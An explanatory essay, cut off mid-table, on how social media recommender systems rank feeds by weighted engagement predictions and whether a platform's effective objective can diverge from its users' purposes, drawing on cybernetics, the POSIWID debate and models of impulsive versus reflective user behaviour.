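# Whether a platform's objective can diverge from its users' purposes, and how to tell

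## How a platform ranks what its users see, and whose goals are involved

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock, such as posts, videos, songs, products, job openings or other people's accounts, and ranks them for a particular person. Recommender systems produce the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter), and are also used by online shops and streaming services. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, which gives the operator, the company or body that runs the platform, far more control over what users see. The operator's reasons for running the platform differ from users' reasons for opening it, and the outcome may match neither. Finding out whether it does requires some knowledge of how the ranking works.

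Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both relied on the observation that customers who buy one thing tend to buy certain others. Social media platforms adopted the technique late. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that until 2016 Twitter simply showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or reposted. In 2010, Facebook still ordered its feed by a short formula that engineers had written by hand. It combined an estimate of how much the user cared about the poster, a fixed weight for the type of item (more for photos than for text) and the item's age. Machine learning has since replaced most of that manual work. The order matters because few people reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported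 that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

### From a stock of posts to a feed

Before anyone opens the app, moderators and their software remove items that break the platform's rules. Billions of items can remain, too many to examine one by one in a fraction of a second, so a quick, rough search first gathers candidates. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, put the usual number at a few hundred to a few thousand. According to the notes X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed, candidates come mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account.

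For each remaining candidate, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X's model covers fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, opening the author's profile, muting, blocking and reporting. The industry uses "engagement" to mean recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The model extrapolates from how people with similar histories responded to similar posts, and it uses very little theory about human beings. Its individual predictions are poor. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate across millions of users.

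Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X gives the formula in this form, and *From Features to Transformers* (2025), a paper on LinkedIn's ranking models, describes the same linear sum. At X, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so they lower a post's score. Platforms also use terms that aren't user actions. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists examples such as a post's estimated toxicity, or the predicted answer to a survey question like "Is this item worth your time?"

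The software then sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments. X marks down repeated posts by one author so that a single account does not fill the screen, and LinkedIn applies further business rules. The software also has to place advertisements in the feed.

As the user scrolls, the platform records what they do. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, spending twenty seconds on each video they watch and skipping half of those they are shown, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Each showing of an item becomes a training example, labelled with the actions the user did or did not take. These labels need careful interpretation because people pay more attention to items near the top, so a click on the first post may be due as much to its position as to its content. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava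 and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn trained its previous ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updated it every day, and that it does the same with the model's successor. Each day's ranking therefore depends in part on what the previous day's ranking showed people.

### Two posts and two sets of weights

An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. Post A is a friend's news and post B is a provocation. The model predicts more likes for A and more replies for B. The probabilities used here are higher than real ones would usually be, to keep the arithmetic short. A like has weight 1 throughout, while the weight of a reply changes from 10 to 1.

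| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 10 | Score if a reply has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.43 | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |

The provocation (post B) ranks first when a reply counts ten times as much as a like, and the friend's news (post A) ranks first when the two count equally. If a hundred such users see post B, the model predicts three likes and four replies, which make 43 points at one point per like and ten per reply. For post A, it predicts ten likes and one reply, or 20 points. The posts tie when a reply is worth 7/3 (about 2.3) likes, and post B ranks first at any higher reply weight.

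The posts, users and predictions don't change at that point. Even a model that predicted every action perfectly wouldn't settle which post should come first, because that depends on how much each action is worth, which the operator decides by choosing the weights. A negative weight can also reverse the order. If B had a 0.005 chance of provoking a block, and a block had a weight of −50, B's score would drop by 0.25 to 0.18, just below A's. The formula doesn't account for why people reply. It counts congratulations under A and insults under B the same, unless the operator adds a term that distinguishes them.

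Some newer systems combine the steps into fewer models, but whatever the design, someone still has to decide what makes one list better than another. At Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, a single model replaced more than fifteen candidate generators along with the pre-ranking and final ranking stages (Lipkina, 2026, *Gryphon-v2*). The engineers trained its ranking part to imitate a larger model so that it would carry over the preferences of the existing ranking. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has a model, OneRec, that can generate a user's list directly, but *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works best as a source of candidates. Time in the app rose by 0.54% when a separate scoring model chose among OneRec's 512 suggestions, and by only 0.01% when OneRec's own top results went straight to users.

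### Four things that people call the goal

Operators mostly rank posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies. A company may care about revenue, about whether users come back next year, and perhaps about civic life, but the software can't use any of these to decide which of two posts to show one person now. It can use engagement because clicks and replies are recorded within seconds, for every post. Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly.

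The purpose of a feed can mean any of four things. Users' purposes are what people come to the platform for and would endorse on reflection, such as news of friends, a laugh or a job. The operator's stated goal is what it publicly says the ranking is for. The coded objective is the quantity engineers built the ranking software to maximise, which in the example is the expected number of points. The effective objective is the outcome that the whole system, including its users, reliably moves towards, whether or not anyone chose it.

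Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, similarly distinguish between what designers want, the proxy they specify and what the system does, for machine learning in general. In one of their examples, senior managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend an annual training session, and employees sit through it but mostly ignore it.

Suppose the training session is about chemical safety. A technician who handles solvents wants to go home uninjured, which fits the managers' stated goal well enough, while her colleague from accounts only wants to get back to his desk. The coded objective is the number of names on the attendance register. It diverges from the managers' goal when a dull session fills the room, and from the technician's purpose whenever she learns more in ten minutes with an experienced workmate, which the register doesn't record. The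 effective objective, a workforce that treats safety as paperwork, differs from all of these. Nobody intended it, and the rule doesn't require it, since a full register is just as compatible with an alert workforce. With a gifted trainer, the same rule might have served both the managers and the technician. A proxy is therefore not a fault in itself, and how far it leads away from the goal depends on what people do under it.

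LinkedIn's feed is an example of a stated goal being turned into a coded objective. Hertel and colleagues give the company's mission as making the world's professionals more productive and successful, and they describe the feed as a source of ideas, learning and inspiration. They write that, to achieve this, the system optimises for a variety of actions, including "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and "contribution" (a like, comment or share). When they tested a new model against the old one, time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%.

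The coded objective has three layers. Engineers train the model to predict actions accurately, the software orders posts by a weighted score, and the company compares versions of the system by time spent and interactions. Any of these may correlate with learning, but none measures it. For example, a member who reads one useful post and leaves to act on it adds little to time spent. The coded objective therefore differs from the stated goal, but determining whether the two conflict would require evidence about what members learned.

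The effective objective is harder to identify than what Rudner and Toner call the system's observed behaviour, because it includes people's behaviour as well as the software's. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to explanations that blame only one side, such as the complaint that people on Twitter are too negative or that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity, because it sees both as describing part of one interaction. If post B tops the feed, the software put it there because of replies that people wrote.

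### What people do and what they say they want

Users' purposes are not directly observable. The two main kinds of evidence about them are revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study demand through purchases instead of satisfaction, which nobody could measure. On this view, someone who buys tea when coffee was available at the same price has shown a preference for tea.

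On a feed, clicks and viewing time are evidence of revealed preferences, while surveys and settings are evidence of stated ones. The distinction is not always clear. Moehring and colleagues list purchases under stated preferences, although Samuelson treated them as the standard case of revealed preference. They also sort signals by whether the user acted on impulse or after thought, how much effort the action took, and how clear its meaning is. These qualities do not always coincide, since a long comment takes effort and often thought but may still express dislike.

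Neither sort of preference is the same as a purpose. Behavioural data is plentiful, but it mixes what people want with habit, impulse and whatever happened to be at the top of the screen. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) notes that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. Survey answers come from a small fraction of users, who may answer carelessly or in the way that flatters them. The user's angry reply to post B is good evidence that B could draw a reply from her, but weak evidence that she would have asked for B. If asked, she might choose A, or she might choose B because she enjoys arguing.

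Users and operators are not the only ones with a stake in the ranking. Advertisers pay for attention, so on a platform funded by advertising, more time spent means more revenue and more data for targeting ads. Producers, such as musicians, publishers, shopkeepers and professional video makers, rely on the ranking to reach an audience. Spotify has to match artists with listeners in a way that satisfies both, or one side will leave. The ranking can also affect people who never use the service. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues give the example of driving directions, which can suit every motorist who follows them and still bring congestion to a quiet neighbourhood.

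## What it means to say that a platform has an objective of its own

A platform's effective objective may belong to nobody, which makes "objective" an odd word for it, since objectives normally belong to someone. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo defend this usage. They argue that a recommender system and its users can together meet an ordinary definition of a goal-driven agent, and that this agent's goal need not be the goal of its users or designers.

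### People as parts of a machine

A social machine is a machine in which people carry out some of the steps. Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti introduced the term in 1999 with the web in mind, but Cristianini and colleagues also apply it to much older arrangements. On a car assembly line, machines do some of the operations and workers do the rest. It doesn't matter who tightens a bolt, as long as someone does it properly and on time. Ford's moving line cut the time needed to build a Model T from 12 hours to about 90 minutes, and no worker on it had to understand the whole process. A post office works in a similar way, with forms and procedures in place of the conveyor belt.

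On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, workers follow a customer's instructions, so the customer decides what the arrangement produces. YouTube gives its viewers no instructions. They look for something to watch, and the software learns from records of their choices what to suggest to other people. This makes viewers part of the system that produces recommendations, even if they don't think of themselves that way.

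Cristianini and colleagues call the behaviour of individual participants the micro level and the behaviour of the whole machine the macro level. The two can conflict. A bidder on eBay wants to pay as little as possible and keep her highest price to herself, but the auction as a whole uses the bids of people like her to find who is willing to pay the most.

### When a machine counts as goal-driven

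An agent here is any system whose actions can change the value of at least one variable in its surroundings. Organisms, devices and organisations all qualify. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its actions, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with its surroundings. An excavator alone is not autonomous, because a driver outside the machine chooses its movements, but the excavator and driver together are.

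An autonomous agent is goal-driven if an observer can model its choices as based on expected utility, which is the value of each action's possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. On average, the choices must be better than random at bringing about some outcome, which then counts as the agent's goal, but they don't have to be the best available. The agent also doesn't have to set the goal itself. Eels don't choose the Sargasso Sea as the place they migrate to, but each eel finds its own way there.

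A feed meets these conditions easily. The software selects a few posts from thousands based on what people did earlier, and no employee picks them. If people stay longer than they would with the same posts in random order, longer visits count as a goal of the system. Cristianini and colleagues attribute the goal to the software and its users together because neither produces the result alone. The same code would recommend different posts if a different population had trained it.

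However, the definition is too broad, because it counts side effects as goals. A feed that keeps people on the platform longer than a random one also drains more phone battery and may start more arguments, so by this definition draining batteries would be a goal too. A difference from random order shows that a system favors some outcomes, but not which of them are goals.

### A guessing game and a league table

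The ESP (extrasensory perception) game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, is a clear example of a system whose objective differs from its participants' purposes. The software pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. Each types words that might describe it, and they score only if they type the same one. Since neither player can read the other's mind, the best strategy is to type the most obvious word for what is in the picture. A word that two strangers choose independently is probably an accurate label, so the owner of the pictures gets a labelled collection from people who are playing for points.

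Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) recount in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* that Google took a licence in 2006 to make its own version. They also repeat a projection that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. Each pair of players would have to label 160,000 images, or nearly four a minute, day and night, for thirty days.

The result depends on the rules as much as on the players. If two friends could choose each other as partners, they might agree to type "cat" every time, scoring on every picture and producing worthless labels. Random pairing makes this very difficult. In mechanism design, as economists call this kind of work, the designer starts from the desired outcome and looks for rules that will bring it about when people pursue their own interests. This works for some auctions and games, but Cristianini and colleagues regard the choice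 of rules as a largely open problem for something like a video platform, where executives might want to prevent outrageous content.

The ESP game supports only half of Cristianini and Scantamburlo's claim. The players play for fun and have no interest in labels, but the inventors wanted labels, so the system's goal is still its designers' goal. University rankings are a better example of a system that has moved away from its designers' intentions. Publishers introduced them to make universities more accountable to the public. A 2007 study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw on, found that universities changed how they selected students, allocated resources and organised work to climb the rankings. Universities also hired "ranking managers" and manipulated internal rules.

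Espeland and Sauder use the term reactivity for cases where people respond to a measure by changing the thing it measures. A school that rises ten places in a ranking may have better teaching or a more skilful ranking manager, and readers can't tell which from the table. Lenders adopted credit scores to speed up their own decisions, but the scores can also change how borrowers behave. A borrower who knows that debt counts for 30% of the score has a reason to pay off a card before applying for a mortgage.

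Cristianini and Scantamburlo conclude that the responses to university rankings redefined the goal of the whole system, for example as the promotion of prestige. The evidence for reactivity is stronger than the evidence for that conclusion, but it shows only that individual universities pursue rank. The case that the system as a whole maintains prestige would be much stronger if, after the publisher changed the formula, universities reorganised themselves around the new indicators and the same famous universities returned to the top.

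### Torpedoes, thermostats and Stafford Beer

The idea that a machine can have a purpose comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of a failed wartime project in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project led Wiener to think of purpose as the narrowing of a gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to extend this account to animals and people.

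In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but their examples are clearer. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final state. A gun fires equally well at a target and at nothing in particular. By contrast, a torpedo that steers by signals from a ship turns when the ship turns. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that depends in this way on error, the difference between the present state and the goal state. Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback.

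A feed is more like the torpedo than the clock, but unlike the torpedo it has no definite end point, because no amount of viewing time would complete its objective. Cristianini and colleagues allow for such goals. On their account, an agent may pursue a goal by maximising something or by holding it steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, gave the cybernetic idea its best-known form: "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). He argued, in a passage Quality Digest quotes, that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions, and that there is no point in ascribing to it a purpose it consistently fails to achieve. The dictum goes back to his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, and he often repeated it in public addresses. Cristianini and colleagues cite it from *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), his address at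 the University of Valladolid.

The blogger nelhage distinguishes two ways people now use the slogan. Some mean that to understand a system, one should study its actual behaviour. An engineer looking for a fault, for example, should check whether a component records messages rather than assume it does because it is supposed to. Others mean that if a harm persists, the people in charge probably want it. Beer called the slogan a statement of "bald fact" and a better starting point than moral judgment, so the first use is closer to his. Accusations against social media companies usually depend on the second, which requires evidence about people's intentions that a feed's behaviour can't supply by itself.

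### Hospitals, buses and side effects

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten against the dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does." A cancer hospital tries to cure everyone but cures only two-thirds of its patients, because cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army was stuck in a years-long stalemate because Russia's army was also trying to win. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying passengers. Nobody thinks these results are the systems' purposes. A system can therefore fail constantly, or have a constant side effect, without either being its purpose. Alexander added that people who quote the dictum tend to pick the result they dislike most and call it the real aim.

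Many readers objected, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence of the slogan was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at something else. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but thought the slogan a bad way to say it, because a system can also try to achieve its purpose and fail. He gave the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that it is trying to keep them out will still predict its behaviour well, and will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

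Aashish Reddy, one of the commenters, replied in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…* that the dictum suits cases where incentives inside the system cause the bad result. A civil service that rewards caution could become quicker by rewarding something else, so its slowness is evidence of how it works, whereas no reorganisation would let a hospital cure every cancer. Reddy also separates goals, which belong to minds, from purposes, which systems can have. Birds' wings are for flying, although nobody had that goal in mind. Alexander treats the two words as synonyms, and it matters little who is right about the vocabulary.

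The point about incentives matters more for platforms, because an operator can change its ranking weights far more easily than a hospital can find a cure. But an effect can be avoidable and still be a side effect. For example, New York could buy electric buses, but producing exhaust is not the purpose of the buses it runs now.

Leah Libresco Sargeant, another commenter, proposed a test for side effects, which asks whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. A cancer hospital would. Alexander liked the test but pointed out that a system may have no single answer. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. Donors and junior staff would accept the change, but the chief executive wouldn't. A platform has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its advertisers, engineers and millions of users would answer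 differently.

A third commenter, Jared Peterson, drew on the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that observers should deduce purposes from behaviour rather than stated goals. Peterson argued that a system can work towards an outcome nobody intended, and adapt and continue when someone pushes against it. Alexander conceded that this makes sense for a system without a designer or any people in it. Feeds have both, so the concession doesn't cover them. But Alexander's best argument against the dictum also considers how a system responds to a push, and it applies to systems with people in them. In his example, a hospital is about to raise its cure rate from 66% to 70%, and someone suggests driving a recovering alcoholic on the medical staff back to drink to return the rate to 66%. The hospital would fire that person. We would expect this if the hospital aimed for the highest possible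 cure rate, but not if it aimed for 66%, and we can tell the two aims apart this way without settling what "purpose" means.

### Three readings of a platform's objective

Suppose that people on a platform quarrel a great deal, that its software gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, and that a critic calls quarrelling the platform's objective. The critic could mean only that this is a useful way to describe the platform. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crossing infers that the person wants to cross, which is quicker than predicting the person's path from their leg movements. By this standard, the same robot can count as an agent while it is running and as a piece of metal when it is scrapped.

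The critic could also mean that the tendency towards quarrels is a real property of the system, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. A heated room with a thermostat has a tendency to return to 20 degrees in the same sense. Cristianini and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that an autonomous agent's behaviour, rather than its designer's intention, reveals its purpose. But their definition relies on what an observer can model, which is closer to Korinek and Balwit's view.

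"The platform's objective" may also be another name for the operator's commercial interest. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarised, and he carries on. The software does what its operator wants and harms other people, which can be explained without giving the system a goal of its own.

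These readings lead to different expectations when something changes.

| What "objective" means | The operator changes its mind but leaves the software alone | The operator cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A useful description | Quarrels continue, if the description has been a good guide so far | No firm prediction; the critic keeps the description if it still fits and drops it if it doesn't |
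| A real property of the system | Quarrels continue, because nothing in the system has changed | Quarrels fall but may return while the weight stays at 1 |
| The operator's commercial interest | The software soon changes too, if the change of mind reflects what now pays | The cut lasts if revenue holds up; if revenue falls, the operator reverses it |

The claim that it is useful to describe a platform as having an objective is the safest of the three because almost nothing could refute it, but that also means it gives little guidance about what would happen under new weights. Evidence could refute the other two. If quarrels disappeared for good as soon as the weight was lowered, they were a product of that one setting, and the system had no lasting tendency to produce them. If they persisted for years while costing the operator money and despite its efforts to get rid of them, its commercial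 interest couldn't explain them.

Another of Korinek and Balwit's invented cases shows how an operator can fail in this way. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to prevent racial bias. But the program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and the bias comes back.

When quarrels return after the weight is cut, it matters how they return. Provocateurs may have learned to write posts that collect likes, in which case the weight can still be 1, or managers may have restored the old weight after a bad quarter. An outsider who saw only the number of quarrels might not be able to tell the two cases apart. A persistent outcome need not be profitable to anyone. In the second case the commercial reading is correct as far as it goes, but the whole system may still have a real tendency to return to an earlier outcome, because the managers are part of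 the platform and their habit of reversing unprofitable changes is one way it returns.

### A criterion for an effective objective

An outcome counts as an effective objective if the system keeps restoring or increasing it when conditions change. Like the account of the torpedo, this criterion is based on correction, and like Alexander's hospital example, it depends on which results the system maintains. Applying it does not require knowing what anyone intends.

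The criterion correctly counts transport, but not exhaust, as an effective objective of the buses, although diesel buses produce both every day. If the city closes a street, the buses take another route and passengers still reach their stops. If the city replaces the diesel engines with electric ones, emissions fall and nobody tries to raise them again.

Suppose moderators on the quarrelsome platform remove the topic that people argue about most, and viewing time dips. If cooking videos then fill the feed and viewing time recovers while quarrels remain rare, viewing time is the better candidate for the effective objective, and quarrels were one way of increasing it. If new quarrels replace the old ones even though cooking videos would have held people just as long, quarrelling itself becomes a candidate. Either recovery would come from feedback between the ranking and its users.

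Anyone who applies the criterion has to say where the system ends, as Alexander's example of a stalemate shows. When one army advances, the other brings up reserves, and the front settles again. As long as the armies are evenly matched, stalemate is an effective objective of the two together, but not of either one separately. Alexander would find this use of "objective" perverse. He makes a similar complaint about people who see homelessness in San Francisco as the purpose of a single system, when some groups there build shelters and others fight attempts to force people into them. The complaint is fair if "objective" suggests a hidden plan. If it doesn't, the claim is only that the outcome will probably persist when one side tries to change it, which is useful to know before trying.

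The criterion also assumes an agent, as Cristianini and colleagues define the term. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every nudge, but unlike a feed, it doesn't choose among actions based on earlier results.

If viewing time recovers once after a change that reduced it, this is only weak evidence that viewing time is the platform's objective, since it may have risen because winter came. The observer needs to compare the affected users with similar users whom the change did not affect, and preferably to study several changes that reduce viewing time in different ways. The changes should also be moderate, because a platform that has lost half its users may never regain its former viewing time, even if that was its objective.

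## How far engagement measures what users want

Operators who rank by engagement treat what users do as a record of what they want. They assume something close to the idea that people always leave when they have had enough, in which case keeping them on a platform for longer would do no harm. This assumption can fail even if an operator cares only about its users, and even on a feed's first day, before the software has learned anything from the effects of its own ranking.

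### Two selves on one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this failure. The platform in their model has no profit motive. It tries to make users as well off as possible but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading them. They compare the operator to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, without knowing whether the guest is delighted or hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

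The user in the model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep it there longer than it would like.

The model has four parameters. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it stays interesting, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

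A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can't leave until one of them fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

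average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that engineers try three changes to a feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items the user wanted | Further items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
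| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to leave | 0.8 | 0.85 | none | none | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine. One raises the user's benefit from 4 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1, but an engineer who sees only session lengths can't tell them apart. If the engineers keep raising p, sessions keep growing until p reaches 5/6, where the average visit lasts ten items and is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting in this way to an addict going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

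Moreishness isn't always bad for users, since a tempting post may also be a good one. If the value of an item in the original feed were 2 + p instead of 2, users would benefit most at a p of about 0.55, with sessions of about six items. Sessions would be longest at a p of about 0.9, with more than fourteen items, but users would get no benefit from them. Removing every tempting post would leave users better off than at 0.9 but worse off than at 0.55.

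Longer sessions can also bring users less benefit when impulse plays no part. Someone with a dripping tap might need two short videos, each worth 5, for a net benefit of 8 after subtracting 1 per video for the time it takes. A padded series of ten videos worth 1.5 each would hold them five times as long for a net benefit of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for users, either it is more moreish than the best feed or it holds their interest for longer with items of lower value.

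The model assumes that whatever pleasure the impulsive self takes in a post adds nothing to the user's benefit. A person who considers half an hour of idle gossip one of the day's treats could fairly object. The model also assumes that users judge correctly what a visit will be worth, that the mix of items stays the same during it, and that no habits form. It proves that longer use can go with lower benefit, but the value of p on Instagram or YouTube has to be measured.

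### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) describe the difficulty more generally. An inversion problem arises when the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring wishes from clicks also requires a theory of how wishes lead to clicks, but people easily overlook this because the meaning of a click seems obvious.

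Their imaginary "smart pantry" learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk, but it also orders more and larger bags of Doritos, a weakness he used to control by buying only small bags. The pantry predicts what he will eat very accurately, yet he is no longer sure he would take it even for free.

More data would correct some measurement errors. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies an algorithm that is designed only to maximise users' welfare but has noisy data about their tastes. Depending on the noise, a minority's favourite content can get anywhere from no exposure to twice the minority's share of the audience. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 listeners prefer jazz and the rest prefer pop, and that one evening's listening reveals each person's taste correctly 80% of the time. Of the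 260 listeners who look like jazz lovers, 80 prefer jazz and 180 prefer pop, so the algorithm does best by playing pop to everybody. After a second evening, 100 listeners have looked like jazz lovers both times, and 64 of them prefer jazz, so the algorithm does better by playing jazz to those 100.

The second evening helps because its errors are independent of the first evening's. But the pantry owner gives in to the same impulse every night, so a thousand nights of data all contain the same error. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise argue that the problem is not technological, since modern algorithms are accurate. Giving the software several objectives to balance is not enough either if none of them measures what users want.

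As a partial remedy, Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing impulsive actions with slower ones. If a type of post draws many clicks but few people read it to the end or comment, the clicks may not show what users want. An audit of Facebook that they describe fits this idea. It found a bias towards users' own ethnic or religious group in the ranking of posts, which people react to quickly, but not in friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully. Another partial remedy is to survey a small sample of users, so that the software could learn which actions go with satisfaction, for which users and which posts.

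Giving more weight to the slower actions makes the estimate less biased, but nobody can know how much bias remains without a mathematical theory of how automatic behaviour works, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that psychology mostly lacks such theories. People also sometimes choose better without deliberating when they are in familiar surroundings and have had plenty of practice.

### Are quick reactions easier to predict?

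*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect errors of inference to favour provocative posts more often than thoughtful ones. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that the software optimises and the human goals that its predictions are supposed to serve. The mismatch comes from the software's design rather than from a malfunction. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next, so they are easier to predict and training on behaviour favours them.

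The support for this argument gets weaker as it goes on. Lerman bases the claim that fast reactions are more frequent and consistent on decades of psychological research into fast and slow thinking. For the claim about prediction, Lerman cites a 2017 study, which Lerman co-wrote, of how people judge answers on one question-and-answer site, Stack Exchange. It found that people who face more information rely more on rules of thumb, which makes their behaviour more predictable. Lerman offers no new data for the last step, that the ranking favours behaviour that is easier to predict.

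The last step needs another premise. If a model confidently predicts that a user will ignore a post, it ranks that post at the bottom of the feed, so being predictable doesn't by itself help a post. But it can help a whole class of posts. Suppose a user would click on three of a hundred provocative posts and three of a hundred essays. The model can pick out ten provocative posts that each have a 30% chance of a click and rule out the other ninety. It can't tell the essays apart, so it gives each a 3% chance. Provocative posts then take all of the top ten places, although the user would have clicked on just as many essays. Whether real feeds work like this depends on how well their models predict clicks on each kind of post, which the operators could check.

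Lerman also concludes that better prediction may make matters worse. In the two-selves model, it does so if the longest sessions come from moreish posts, but not if they come from posts that people stay interested in. Lerman's larger claims, which connect functional misalignment with political polarisation and teenagers' mental health, also depend on feedback loops. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media harms mental health.

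### A rare rejection and many clicks

An operator could also try to measure how strongly each action indicates that the user valued an item. Milli, Belli and Hardt did this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), using three days of data on recommended notifications. These notifications cover millions of users but are not the main feed. The paper treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable that users' actions reflect imperfectly, much as psychologists treat depression as something a questionnaire reflects imperfectly.

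The method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning the researchers are willing to assume. Liking a tweet would be an unreliable anchor because people also use likes to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. If a user presses it, the estimated probability that they valued the notification is zero, even if they opened it and spent a minute on the tweet.

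Even a few presses of the button help determine how much every other action counts, including actions where nobody pressed it. Suppose users press it on one in a hundred of the unwanted notifications they open. If 10,000 opened notifications lead to 35 presses, about 3,500 of them were unwanted. If 10,000 notifications that users lingered over lead to 20 presses, about 2,000 were unwanted, so lingering is better evidence of value than opening.

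This calculation goes wrong if it doesn't account for the many people who open a notification to find out what it is and only then reject it. In a version of the model that left this out, opening a notification seemed to be a sign of dislike. The table gives the estimated probability that the user valued a notification, given each action. Before any action, the probability is 0.5.

| Action | Ignoring that people often open before rejecting | Allowing for it |
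|---|---|---|
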